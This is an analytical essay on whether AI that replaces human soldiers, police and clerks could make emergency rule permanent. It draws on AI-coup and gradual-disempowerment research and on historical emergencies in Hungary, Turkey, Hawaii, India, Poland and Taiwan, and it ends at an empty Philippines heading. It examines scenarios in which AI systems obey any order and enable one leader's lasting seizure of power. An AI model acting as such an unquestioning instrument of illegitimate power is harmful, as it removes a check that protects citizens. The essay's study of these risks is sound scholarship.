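# Emergency control of AI when enforcement no longer needs human cooperation

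## The argument that automated enforcement would make emergency rule permanent

Governments in a crisis often act outside their ordinary law. They close banks, impose curfews, hold people without trial and put soldiers on the streets. Most democratic constitutions allow for this. *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a primer from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that advises on constitution-writing, explains that such provisions may allow governments to limit or suspend some rights, set aside some checks to concentrate decisions in the central executive, and even delay elections. These powers are meant to restore normality and should lapse once it returns.

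Governments have always needed soldiers, police officers, clerks, engineers and others to carry out these powers, and some of those people have refused. Several writers hold that this dependence limits what any ruler can do, and that advanced AI could remove it. The worry about emergencies is that whoever took control of AI during a crisis could keep that control for good by using AI to do the policing and office work.

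### Terms

A *state of emergency* is a declared period in which a government may use powers, or suspend rights, beyond what ordinary law allows. Franklin Roosevelt used emergency powers to close every bank in the United States in March 1933, Canada's government used them to intern Japanese Canadians in the 1940s, and Donald Trump declared trade imbalances an emergency in 2025 to impose tariffs. The argument about AI concerns severe uses of these powers.

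*Martial law* is a form of emergency rule in which the military takes over policing, courts or administration from civilians. Soldiers enforce the law in place of local police, officers make policy, and military tribunals try the accused, according to a 2022 explainer from the news site Axios. Hawaii came under martial law after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In August 1942, military police arrested Harry White, a Honolulu stockbroker, according to History News Network's *Martial Law in the United States*. White's alleged crime, embezzling a client's money, had nothing to do with the armed forces.

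*Enforcement* means watching people, finding those who disobey, and stopping, detaining or punishing them. White's arrest is an example. *Administration* is the office work of governing, such as registering, paying, licensing, ordering and record-keeping. In 1933 it included licensing financially sound banks to reopen.

In *automated enforcement*, machines watch, decide or use force in place of people. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, imagines a single system that identifies every visa overstay in the United States and generates an enforcement action for each.

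*Emergency control of AI* is control over advanced AI systems, their developers or their computing power, taken under emergency authority during or after a crisis. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes a hypothetical case. In it, a government centralises AI development on national security grounds and restricts the most dangerous capabilities, while the president and a few senior officials keep the best hacking tools to themselves.

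The argument depends on both emergency control of AI and automated enforcement, and a government could have the first without the second. If it seized a company's data centres only to switch them off, it would gain no automated police force and the argument would not apply. The two are linked because a government that takes over the most capable AI systems also acquires a possible substitute for its own staff.

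### The six premises

Set out in steps, with a short name for each, the argument is this:

1. **Need.** Rulers need many people to carry out emergency rule.
2. **Refusal.** Those people can refuse, and sometimes do.
3. **History.** Refusal is a main reason why societies managed to reverse past emergencies.
4. **Replacement.** AI can replace those people.
5. **Obedience.** The AI systems will not refuse.
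6. **No other exit.** Nothing else would end the rule.

The conclusion is that emergency control, once someone had taken it and automated it, would be permanent.

Premise 1 covers keeping the list of names, paying the guards and running the power station, as well as making the arrest. In premise 2, *refusal* means declining to carry out an order, openly or silently, so it includes a clerk who quietly leaves a file unprocessed as well as a regiment that stays in its barracks. Much resistance is milder. *Friction* means delay, queries, narrow readings and half-hearted work that slow an order without openly defying it. Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the US Justice Department's National Security Division, describes civil servants who slow-roll directives or misinterpret guidance, and others who never learn what the president wants.

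The conclusion follows from premises 4, 5 and 6 alone. If machines do the work of enforcement and never refuse, and nothing else can end the rule, then the rule does not end, whatever happened in Hawaii in the 1940s. But premise 6 is a claim about a future that nobody can observe, and premise 3 is meant to support it with historical evidence. If refusal was the main reason earlier emergencies ended, a ruler who no longer has to fear refusal has little left to fear. If they ended mainly for some other reason, that reason may still apply.

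Either of premises 4 and 5 could also hold without the other. A machine might be able to run a prison but refuse to hold people there without a court order. Another might accept every order but lack the ability to carry out half of them. Replacement depends on what AI can do and where governments use it, while obedience depends on how developers train it and whose commands it follows. Rather than take obedience for granted, Forethought argues that leaders have strong reasons to push for it and that a crisis would weaken the scrutiny standing in their way.

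One of Rozenshtein's hypothetical cases shows how such rule might begin. A foreign adversary uses AI to attack the power grid, the financial system or water treatment plants. Within hours the president invokes several emergency powers at once, and software starts to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis passes in perhaps 48 hours, but the monitoring continues. If people did this work by hand, a great many of them would have to keep coming to work after the crisis had ended, and some might stop. An automated system keeps running until someone with both the authority and the access turns it off.

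### Who has argued for it

The central idea is older than modern AI. The political theorist Arendt (1969) wrote in *Reflections on Violence* that no government had ever rested on violence alone, and that only robot soldiers could change this. Recent versions of the argument reach the same idea in different ways.

Forethought's report on coups argues that AI loyal to one leader could replace the soldiers and officials whose support every coup has needed. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, in which automated security forces replace people who can refuse orders. In their account, this can happen without an emergency or anyone plotting it. Rozenshtein argues that AI would expand the American president's emergency powers and give the president working control over a bureaucracy too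 large for any one person to direct.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that an autocracy's need for people to carry out its orders limits how repressive it can be, and that an autocracy with powerful AI would have no such limit. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he warned that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained humans would be more likely to object to.

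These writers disagree on how capable AI would have to be. Forethought has in mind systems that surpass top human experts and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. In April 2025, it considered such systems well beyond existing AI. In October 2025, Rozenshtein thought that existing tools, or those of the next few years, would be enough to concentrate power in the presidency.

They also differ about the past. Rozenshtein argues that the main limit on emergency powers was that emergencies were rare and came to an end. In his view, AI removes that limit by giving hostile states a constant means of attack, so a president can always point to a threat. This argument reaches permanent emergency powers without relying on premise 3, so someone could reject everything the six premises say about refusal and still share Rozenshtein's worry.

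### Permanent, or only harder to reverse

People often use the same words for two different claims. The strong claim is that automated emergency control would be permanent. This would be *lock-in*, a state in which those who hold power can keep it indefinitely and nobody else can realistically change that. The weak claim is that such control would be harder to reverse than earlier emergency rule, because there would be fewer ways to end it or because those ways would be slower and more difficult.

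The writers above shift between the weak claim and the strong one, usually with a hedge. Forethought says that coup leaders "could potentially stay in power indefinitely". Kulveit and colleagues describe an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence. In January Amodei described AI-assisted repression as extremely difficult to reform or overthrow, which is the weak claim. By June he described it as "potentially permanent", which is the strong claim with a qualifier.

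Simple arithmetic shows how much the claims differ. Suppose that each year refusal has a fixed chance *r* of ending emergency rule, and that something else, such as an election, a court ruling, a foreign power or the ruler's death, has a fixed chance *o* of ending it. If the two never fall in the same year, the rule lasts 1/(*r* + *o*) years on average. With obedient machines, *r* is zero and the average becomes 1/*o* years. The figures below are invented, and in every row the rule would last ten years on average with human staff.

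| Chance per year that refusal ends it | Chance per year that something else ends it | Average length with human staff | Average length with obedient machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 10 years | 50 years |
| 2% | 8% | 10 years | 12.5 years |
| 10% | 0% | 10 years | no end |

Only the last row is the strong claim. The middle row is what remains if premise 3 is only partly true. In that case, refusal to enforce was one of several ways emergency rule could end, and automation removes it but leaves the others working mostly as before. The first row is a severe form of the weak claim. The difference between fifty years and forever would matter little to a forty-year-old living under such a government.

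The sum treats the exits as independent, which omits a point in favour of the strong claim. A court ruling ends an emergency only if officials act on it, and a lost election removes a ruler only if the guards let the winner into the building. Where other exits depend on human cooperation in this way, removing refusal also lowers *o* and moves the middle row closer to the last one. A defender of the strong claim would do well to argue this, because it could establish premise 6 without showing that refusal ended most emergencies by itself.

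Weakening premise 1 or premise 2 weakens the argument about AI, but only by implying that emergency rule was already about as hard to escape as it will ever be. Perhaps a small loyal core was always enough; Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. Or perhaps nearly everyone obeys nearly all the time. In either case, human staff never restrained rulers much, and replacing them changes little. Counting refusals can't settle whether staff restrained rulers, because a ruler who expects soldiers to disobey an order may never give it. Kulveit and colleagues similarly say that a government cannot antagonise its security forces too much, or harm too many of the people from whom it recruits them.

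If premise 4 holds only in part, refusal becomes less likely but remains possible. Machines might take over the surveillance and paperwork while people still make the arrests and keep the data centres running. In the first row of the table, automation that halved the chance of refusal, from 8% to 4%, would raise the average duration of emergency rule from ten years to about seventeen. Much would depend on which people were still needed. Forty technicians who cannot be replaced may have more leverage than ten thousand guards who can, but forty people are also easier to watch and bribe. Amodei's fear of too few "fingers on the button" applies to this case, since it concerns a force that a handful of people could operate rather than one that needs nobody.

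If premise 5 fails and AI systems refuse some unlawful orders, their refusals still act as a check on the ruler. That check lasts only as long as the ruler cannot retrain the systems or replace them with more compliant ones, so the conclusion then depends on who controls training. Premise 6 is the strictest of the six, because emergency rule would not be permanent if even one other exit had a steady chance of opening each year, however small.

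The strong claim therefore requires premises 4 and 5 to be almost completely true and premise 6 to be true without exception. The weak claim doesn't depend on premise 6 and requires only partial versions of the rest, so it will often survive an objection that defeats the strong claim. Which claim is right affects what a government should do when an AI system is causing harm and emergency powers look like the quickest way to stop it. If the weak claim is right, the added difficulty of getting those powers back is a drawback, possibly a large one, to weigh against the harm they would prevent. If the strong claim is right, nobody could correct a mistaken grant of those powers, so even a small chance of making that mistake would be a strong reason against handing enforcement to machines.

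## What it means for an emergency to end, and how often it does

According to premise 3, refusal is a main reason why societies reversed past emergencies. This assumes that they did reverse them, and "reversed" can mean at least three things.

An emergency reaches its *formal end* when the declaration expires or someone with the authority revokes it. Decrees, detentions, taxes and new offices can outlast the declaration that allowed them, so their repeal is a separate matter. *Substantive reversal* is the return of rights, institutions and the distribution of power to roughly what they were before the emergency.

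A country can have any of these without the others. US President Harry Truman declared an emergency in 1950 over the fighting in Korea, and it stayed in law until 1976, according to Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* Few Americans would have noticed it in 1960. The case that matters for AI is the opposite one, in which the emergency ends in law but whoever gained power from it keeps that power. For example, a ruler who revoked the declaration but kept an obedient automated police force would have given up very little.

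### Hungary, 2020 to 2026

On 30 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Hungary's parliament gave Prime Minister Viktor Orbán the power to rule by decree with no end date. The same law allowed prison sentences of up to five years for reporting about Covid-19, according to V-Dem, a research institute that scores the world's democracies. Hungary's constitution calls this kind of emergency a "state of danger". While it lasts, the government can issue decrees without parliament's approval and override existing laws.

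Hungary's emergency first ended within three months. In late May 2020 the government announced that it would give up its powers, but it also presented a new bill. Human Rights Watch's *Ending Hungary's State of Emergency Won't End Authoritarianism* (2020) warned that the bill would let the government rule by decree again in a future health emergency, with minimal scrutiny from parliament or the courts. By November rule by decree was back. In May 2022 the government declared a new emergency over the war in Ukraine, which it repeatedly renewed. A count of formal endings alone would show that Hungary left emergency rule in June 2020.

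Horváth counted more than 1,000 Hungarian emergency decrees since March 2020, which overrode more than 200 pieces of legislation for varying periods (*Government by Decree*, 2026). Over a hundred of the decrees had no discernible connection with either the pandemic or the war. One of these gave the justice minister access to investigative and secret service files in a human trafficking case (Telex, *Hungarian parliament extends state of danger until next May*, 2025).

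From January 2026, the Hungarian government needed the consent of two-thirds of parliament before a decree could override a law (Hetzmann, 2025, *Hungary prepares to implement constitutional amendments limiting emergency powers*). But Orbán's coalition held two-thirds of the seats. On 3 February, the government issued a decree that ended pending lawsuits over a levy on local councils, including one by the city of Budapest. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) called the new safeguard largely illusory.

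Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the general election on 12 April 2026. Eight days later Magyar asked the outgoing government to extend the emergency until 31 May, but it refused. According to XpatLoop's *Extension of Wartime State of Emergency in Hungary Requested by Magyar* (2026), he wanted the extension because at least 160 legal provisions worked only under the emergency, and the incoming government needed several weeks to amend them. If the emergency lapsed, all the decrees would lapse with it. Magyar had said that refusing would make sense only if Orbán's side wanted to cripple the country on the new government's first day, according to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026).

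So the new parliament used its first sitting, on 9 May, to turn some of the decrees into ordinary law. A Tisza member submitted the bill, and it passed by 190 votes to 6 under a fast-track procedure, according to XpatLoop's *State of Emergency in Hungary Continues* (2026). It became Act XIV of 2026 and took effect on 14 May, the day Magyar announced the end of rule by decree. The method predated the new parliament. Hungary's parliament had received a bill with the same title in 2025, while Orbán was still in office (Országgyűlés, 2025).

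Much of what the act kept is economic. The official explanation in Magyar Közlöny's *Indokolások Tára* (2026) lists a freeze on mortgage interest rates at October 2021 levels, a cap on fuel prices, limits on shops' profit margins, and tax relief for restaurants. Farmers who had lost crops to frost or drought could postpone loan payments until 30 November 2026, and farmers whose herds had caught foot-and-mouth disease could postpone them until 30 June 2027.

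Under the act, police may still close a business for up to three months during criminal proceedings over certain offences on the premises, such as drug dealing. A decree of December 2025 had moved institutions for young offenders towards the prison service. These institutions now answer to the minister in charge of prisons, and a uniformed prison officer runs each one. The act also keeps the decree's provision that young people held there can report abuse to a police officer without the staff knowing.

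Parliament let some rules lapse, such as a simpler way of reporting local business tax. Deloitte's *Emergency decrees* points out that the act labels some rules as transitional but sets no end date for many others. A later government might phase these out, or they might become a permanent part of Hungarian law.

Hungary repealed only some of the measures, but the power to make law went back to parliament, so this list does not show a failure to reverse the emergency. A fuel price cap, for example, does not help anyone stay in power. The new government kept it because households and businesses had come to rely on it, and parliament can now repeal it by an ordinary vote. Who can change the measures now is therefore a better test of whether power has returned to where it was than how many measures survive.

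Hungary still falls short of substantive reversal. Its second emergency, over migration, dates from 2016. ECRE described it in the *AIDA Country Report on Hungary* as a "quasi-permanent legal regime" that allows the authorities to push people back across the border without legal procedure. In September 2026 Magyar's government extended it to the end of the year, although Human Rights Watch objected in *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) that the conditions for it no longer existed. Magyar argued that even a small legal change could weaken the border and promised a lawful replacement, according to XpatLoop's *Migration State of Emergency in Hungary Extended until Year End* (2026). In November the European Commission noted that rule by decree had ended but still had concerns about corruption safeguards and judicial oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends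 Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026).

Hungary would meet the definition of substantive reversal if it returned to how it was in February 2020, before the pandemic emergency, but that would restore little of its democracy. Orbán had already been in office for ten years when the emergency began. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* dates the rapid erosion of Hungarian democracy from 2010, and describes repeated changes to the constitution's emergency rules as one of the main means of that erosion.

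### Turkey, 2016 to 2018

Turkey's emergency was shorter than Hungary's and did more lasting damage. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared it after a failed coup in July 2016, and it let him issue decrees with the force of law. Under it the government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and shut down 1,500 civil groups, according to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019).

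While the emergency was in force, Turkey also amended its constitution to replace the parliamentary system with a presidential one and give the president extensive powers. The Israel Democracy Institute notes that political activity was restricted at the time and there was little public debate. The emergency ended in 2018, but Erdoğan has since governed by decree under the amended constitution.

Erdoğan gave up little when the emergency formally ended, because the constitution now gave him many of the powers the emergency had. Orbán's government, by contrast, still needed parliament to renew its emergency in the sixth year, and when it lost an election, its decrees lapsed unless the winners chose to keep them. The length of an emergency is therefore a poor guide to how reversible it is. A leader may even be most willing to end one after securing the same powers by other means.

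### What the cross-country studies measured

Governments often declare emergencies. *State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019, and that 99 were under one at the same time in May 2020. Most of these emergencies never became famous, so well-known cases like Turkey's are a poor guide to what usually happens.

*Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024), a chapter of the same book, provides the most direct evidence on substantive reversal. It examines 850 emergencies around the world and measures how quickly each country regained its previous institutional quality and civil liberties. A fair share of countries did so very rapidly, but in countries with certain political characteristics the return could take very long and might never happen in practice. The return was slower where the constitution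 gave the executive more additional power during an emergency.

Because this design compares each country with its own past, it can mislead in two ways. A dictatorship with few liberties to lose can easily return to its starting point, so a quick return is not always a good sign. A country that declares repeated emergencies may start the later ones from a level that the earlier ones had already lowered. If Hungary's civil liberties fell in 2020 and stayed down, for example, the 2022 emergency could look harmless by this measure.

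*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined whether governments followed their own constitutions, and classed 115 of 853 declarations, or about 13 percent, as unlawful. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its powers during it, or let it run past the constitution's maximum term. Only the last of these concerns the formal end, so at most 115 emergencies outlasted a constitutional time limit, and probably fewer did. This is fairly encouraging about formal ends, but it is weaker evidence of how long emergencies really last, because a government can keep renewing one by the rules without breaking any limit. Egypt's state of emergency, for example, lasted from 1981 until 2012.

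In that study, autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their constitutions. The pandemic reversed this pattern. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies in 2020 and 2021 were substantially more likely in democracies, and that countries with better rule of law had a higher risk of unlawful behaviour.

The most quoted figure comes from *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), which used data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the figure at 59 percent for the same period and number of countries. The size of the estimate depends on the method of analysis, but both versions found that erosion was more likely under a state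 of emergency.

On the political science site Good Authority, Lührmann and Rooney describe the method behind the earlier version. V-Dem's data, which draw on the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts, showed 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. Lührmann and Rooney matched these cases against records of declared emergencies and allowed for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

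"75 percent more likely" describes a relative increase, not a 75 percent chance of erosion. If a democracy had a 2 percent chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, an emergency would raise that to 3.5 percent, and erosion would still not start in 96 or 97 of every hundred emergency years. But where a significant decline coincided with an emergency, Lührmann and Rooney found that democracy went on to collapse in 86 percent of cases.

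### Leaders who mean to erode democracy also declare emergencies

These figures do not show how much of the erosion the emergencies caused. A president who already intends to jail opponents has a reason to declare an emergency first. Democracy would then decline more often under emergencies even if the emergency powers made no difference, because the president's intentions would cause both the declaration and the decline. Statisticians call this a selection problem. Controlling for economic development and inequality does not solve it, since neither measures what a leader wants. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged the difficulty in 2019 when they compared an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make the patient worse.

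A wave of terrorist attacks might damage a democracy whether or not anyone declared an emergency. The law review essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* describes three ways attacks could do this: through emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and a populist style of politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most.

Choosing cases by their outcome causes a similar problem. The Israel Democracy Institute studied South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, all stable democracies that later declined. We can learn from these cases how leaders used emergency powers along the way, but not how many other countries used such powers without harm. The institute says many democracies have.

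Natural disasters partly avoid this problem, because an earthquake does not depend on who is in office. Bjørnskov and Voigt treat disasters as external to government policy, whereas terrorism and domestic unrest are partly responses to it. An earlier study of disasters by Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022, *Emergencies*) found that basic human rights suffered more in places where it was easier to declare an emergency. They thought it most plausible that governments were using disasters as a pretext to gain power. Their book gives the example of Rafael Trujillo, who had only just become president of the Dominican Republic in 1930 when a hurricane struck. He used the hurricane to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law, and then ruled for decades.

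This suggests that the powers themselves do some harm, beyond attracting leaders who would have done harm anyway. It isn't conclusive, because a leader still decides whether to declare an emergency after a flood. The finding that return is slower under more generous constitutions is also suggestive but inconclusive. Most leaders inherit their constitution, so its emergency rules usually don't reflect their intentions, but some leaders rewrite those rules. Mészáros (2024), in *How Misuse of Emergency Powers Dismantled the Rule of Law in Hungary*, describes how a constitutional amendment under Orbán widened the government's emergency powers further.

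### The baseline the argument may assume

Selection makes the effect of emergency powers harder to measure, but it is partly relevant to the argument about AI, because the right comparison depends on who takes control. If a government seized data centres after an accident and wanted to give them back, the best guide would be ordinary emergencies, many of which had no lasting effect on rights or institutions. If a leader seized them in order to keep them, the better guide would be the emergencies that such leaders declared in the past, including Turkey's and Hungary's.

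A single average for both groups would be misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine emergencies in ten end after six months and the tenth lasts thirty years. The average is about three and a half years, though no emergency lasts close to that long. Automated enforcement would matter mainly in the tenth, since in the other nine the government gives up its powers more or less willingly. But even in the tenth, human soldiers and officials had already kept the system running for three decades.

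We can therefore assume that most past emergencies legally ended within their constitutional limits, and that many countries soon recovered the rights and institutions they had before. But when an executive gained a great deal of power and wanted to keep it, we can't assume that reversal was the normal result. In those cases the return was often slow or partial, and sometimes it never came, even though every order still needed people to carry it out. Automation would reduce the chance of a full return, which was already poor in such cases. How much it would do so depends on whether the cases that did end were ended by people refusing to carry out orders. In Hungary, at least, the change came through an election.

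## How past emergencies and martial law were brought to an end

An election ended rule by decree in Hungary, while Turkey's president kept most of his emergency powers under a new constitution. Five older cases, from Hawaii, India, Poland, Taiwan and the Philippines, are a better test of premise 3.

The premise concerns the people who carry out the ruler's orders, such as soldiers, police officers, judges and clerks. Protesters and strikers can also bring down a government, but they are not part of this group, and a ruler who replaces the police with machines will still face crowds. So in each case we need to know whether the people running the emergency stopped running it, and whether the ruler gave up for fear that they would. *Actual refusal* happens when those people decline an order. *Anticipated refusal* happens when a ruler expects them to decline, and so either withholds the order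 or abandons the emergency.

### Hawaii, 1941 to 1944

On the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the army commander Walter Short pressed Hawaii's governor to sign a declaration of martial law that army lawyers had drafted. Short then declared himself military governor. Army officers, most of them without legal training, tried civilians in "provost courts" without juries. Of 22,480 such trials in Honolulu in 1942 and 1943, 99 percent ended in conviction, according to Densho Encyclopedia's *Duncan v. Kahanamoku*. People could shorten their sentences by giving blood.

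Opposition came from inside the government. Harold Ickes, the US interior secretary, thought the governor had been too meek with the army. In the summer of 1942 Ingram Stainback, a federal judge and vocal critic of martial law, became governor, according to *Personal Justice Denied*, a federal commission's report on the wartime treatment of Japanese Americans. Stainback met almost daily in Washington for more than a month with the departments of War, Justice and the Interior. War Department officials insisted on keeping military government, particularly to control labour. Under the compromise Stainback accepted, civilians took back most of the government on 10 March 1943, but martial law stayed in force, as did the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention.

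Few residents had asked for even this much change. In a letter from the U.S. Department of the Interior (1943), Ickes's assistant Robert Horton reported that it "had little popular support" and that a poll would probably have shown a majority against it. Horton attributed this to a vague fear of invasion. Some people in the sugar and pineapple businesses also wanted to keep their useful contacts in the military governor's office.

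That summer a federal judge in Honolulu, Delbert Metzger, did refuse an order. On 16 August 1943 he ruled that the March changes had restored habeas corpus, and he ordered the new military governor, Robert Richardson, to bring two interned German Americans to court. Military police physically stopped the deputy marshal who tried to serve the papers. On 25 August Metzger fined Richardson $5,000 for contempt. About fifteen minutes later an army officer handed Metzger an order that forbade him to continue, on penalty of up to a year in prison, according to the government's *Memorandum of Chronology, Hawaiian Habeas Corpus Cases* (1943).

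Metzger would not withdraw the ruling. Even newspapers that accepted martial law called General Richardson a tyrant, according to Densho Encyclopedia's *Seifert and Glockner cases*. In October officials sent Seifert and Glockner to the mainland and freed them, which left the court with nothing to decide. Martial law continued for another year. The military police, whose refusal would have mattered most, obeyed Richardson.

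Metzger tried again in April 1944, after a military court convicted Lloyd Duncan, a civilian navy employee, of assaulting two marine sentries. Richardson and Admiral Chester Nimitz testified that military government should continue, but both agreed that an invasion was now practically impossible. In *Ex Parte Duncan*, Metzger (1944) wrote that martial law could not rest on "any claim of military convenience". He ruled that the office of military governor did not lawfully exist. He also ordered the release of Harry White, the stockbroker whom military police had arrested in 1942. The army appealed.

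President Roosevelt ended martial law in Hawaii on 24 October 1944, shortly before that year's presidential election. Few if any of the orders on censorship, labour, the curfew and enemy aliens changed, according to *Personal Justice Denied*, but a civilian court now tried people accused of breaking them. A week later, an appeals court reinstated the convictions of two civilians whom military courts had tried. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the army in *Duncan v. Kahanamoku* (1946), sixteen months after martial law had ended. It held that the territory's founding statute had never let the military replace civilian courts with its own.

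Martial law ended more because Richardson had a superior who could overrule him than because of anything Metzger did. Civilian officials pressed for the change for two years, the threat of invasion faded, and the president signed the proclamation ending martial law without any soldier having to refuse an order.

Bureaucratic delay made martial law in Hawaii milder but did not hasten its end. In early 1942 Washington wanted to remove up to 100,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the islands. Delos Emmons, the commanding general, never openly opposed the plan, but he kept citing shortages of ships, building materials, guards and skilled workers until the pressure passed. The authorities took fewer than 2,000 of Hawaii's nearly 158,000 residents of Japanese descent into custody during the war.

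### India, 1975 to 1977

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi governed under emergency powers from June 1975 to March 1977 and jailed almost all opposition leaders, according to The Indian Express' *The Story of the Emergency* (2024). Shortly before the Emergency began, the opposition leader Jayaprakash Narayan had publicly asked the army, the police and the civil service to obey the constitution instead of Gandhi. They largely kept working for her. *Interpreting the Emergency* (Jaffrelot and Anil, 2021) points out that the same politicians, judges, civil servants and police governed India before and during the Emergency.

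The army may be an exception. General T. N. Raina, its chief, reportedly declined to help impose the Emergency and refused to lend soldiers and water trucks for a rally of Gandhi's Congress party. Both stories come from The Quint's *What was the Army Doing During the Emergency?*, which draws on a book about the Indian military and on the recollections of retired officers. *The Dog That Did Not Bark* (Shah, 2017) attributes the army's distance from politics to strong civilian control and to training that taught officers to accept it. If Raina did refuse, it made little difference to Gandhi, because the police could make the arrests.

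On 18 January 1977 Gandhi surprised almost everyone by announcing an election on the radio. Parliament had extended its own term by a year only two months earlier, and she could legally have waited another fifteen months. Historians still disagree about her reasons. Weiner (1977), in *The 1977 Parliamentary Elections in India*, thought she apparently expected voters to endorse the Emergency. *Why Did Indira Gandhi Call for Elections in January 1977?*, an Open Magazine article by the son of her information adviser, says she told two advisers in November 1976 that she would lose but absolutely had to hold the vote. It also says that when the Intelligence Bureau forecast that she would win 340 seats, she remarked that the Bureau was telling her what it thought she wanted to hear.

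These accounts cannot both be right about whether she expected to win. The adviser's son had better access to her circle than Weiner, but he also had a family reason to remember her generously, and he wrote decades after she had lost. The disagreement hardly matters for premise 3, because neither account attributes her decision to call the election to a fear that the police or the army would stop obeying.

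The opposition did not force Indira Gandhi to call the election. By November 1976 more than thirty leaders of the RSS, a Hindu nationalist organisation with some 40,000 members in jail, had offered to support the Emergency if she released the prisoners, according to Open Magazine. Most foreign leaders had criticised her mildly or not at all. A compulsory sterilisation programme run by her son Sanjay had caused widespread anger in northern India, but it had not stopped the government from working. Jaffrelot and Anil conclude that the Emergency would probably have continued if she had not called the election.

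Congress fell from 352 seats in 1971 to 154, and Gandhi lost her own seat, according to the study guide BharatNotes. The new parliament reversed an amendment that had limited the courts' power to review emergencies, as the Israel Democracy Institute notes. It also required the whole cabinet, not just the prime minister, to recommend an emergency in writing before a president could declare one. Jaffrelot and Anil agree that most of the damage to political institutions was soon undone, although the winners quickly brought back detention without trial.

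The likelihood of refusal might still have mattered after the votes were counted. To stay in office after losing, Gandhi would have needed officials, police and perhaps soldiers to side with her against the new majority, and Shah's account of the army suggests that it would not have done so. This is a guess, since there is no sign that she considered staying. But premise 3 does not distinguish between why she called the election and why its result was binding. Nobody's refusal made her call it, though the likelihood of refusal may have helped to make the result binding.

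### Poland, 1981 to 1983

Martial law in Poland ended because it had succeeded. On the night of 12 December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who led the Communist party, the government and the defence ministry, sent 80,000 soldiers and more than 60,000 militiamen and secret policemen against Solidarity, a trade union with ten million members. Kozłowski writes on the website Polish History that Jaruzelski and his circle prepared in strict secrecy and hoped speed would paralyse society before it could defend itself.

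Many Poles who sympathised with Solidarity tried repeatedly to make the regime lift martial law, but official pressure overcame them each time, according to the online handbook Country Studies. The government imprisoned thousands of activists and dissolved the union.

The Polish regime then eased martial law in stages. In July 1982 Jaruzelski promised to release most of the internees, including all the women, according to Time's *Jaruzelski eases up on martial law, but not much*. By the end of the year the generals felt secure enough to free Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, whom they now called the "former leader of a former union". They lifted martial law in July 1983, after nineteen months.

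Poland's rulers gave up little when they lifted martial law. Jaruzelski warned as he announced the end that the state would curb opposition as aggressively as before, according to Time's *Martial law is lifted, but the government's powers increase*. On the day it revoked martial law, parliament also amended the constitution and gave the government special powers until 1985. The Coordinating Office Abroad of NSZZ Solidarność protested in its *Declaration Concerning the Lifting of the State of War in Poland* (1983) that this in no way restored the law as it had stood before December 1981. Jaruzelski and his generals kept the most important posts, and Communist rule lasted until 1989.

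Foreign pressure may explain part of the timing. In December 1982 the United States said it would lift economic sanctions once Poland had released all political prisoners, restored free trade unions and completely lifted martial law, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Poland Martial Law Ending* (1982). Jaruzelski met the last condition but did not restore Solidarity. If sanctions influenced him, they led him to make the concession that was easiest for him.

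### Taiwan, 1949 to 1987

Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, imposed martial law in 1949, the year it lost the Chinese civil war to the Communists. It banned new political parties and allowed military courts to try civilians. Police officers and soldiers enforced these rules for 38 years.

The last stage took about fourteen months. In May 1986 more than two hundred opposition figures staged a sit-in against martial law at a temple in Taipei. On 28 September they founded the Democratic Progressive Party in defiance of the ban, according to Sound Traces' *Martial Law Lifted in Taiwan*. Nine days later President Chiang Ching-kuo told the publisher of the *Washington Post* he intended to lift martial law. He did so on 15 July 1987, after a new National Security Act was in place, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Parliament had approved the change unanimously, though some opposition members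 complained that the new security measures were almost as oppressive as martial law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

Observers at the time gave several reasons for the end of martial law in Taiwan. The most common, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Reform in Taiwan*, was that Chiang wanted to leave a good legacy and had to overcome hard-liners in his own party to do it. Many scholars instead credited the opposition and its street protests. The Los Angeles Times' *Martial Law in Taiwan to End Tonight* reports that others thought Chiang wanted to improve Taiwan's image in the United States, its main arms supplier. civilresistance.info's *Taiwan, 1970s and 1980s* adds that the country had grown richer and more capitalist, and that its politics were adjusting.

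These explanations could all be true at once, and none of them involves a soldier or police officer who disobeyed. But the founders of the new party had openly broken martial law, and Chiang chose to accommodate them. He might have doubted that his security forces would carry out a large crackdown. He might equally have trusted them completely and worried about Washington, or about his reputation, which at 77 he had little time left to change.

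### The Philippines, 1972 to 1986

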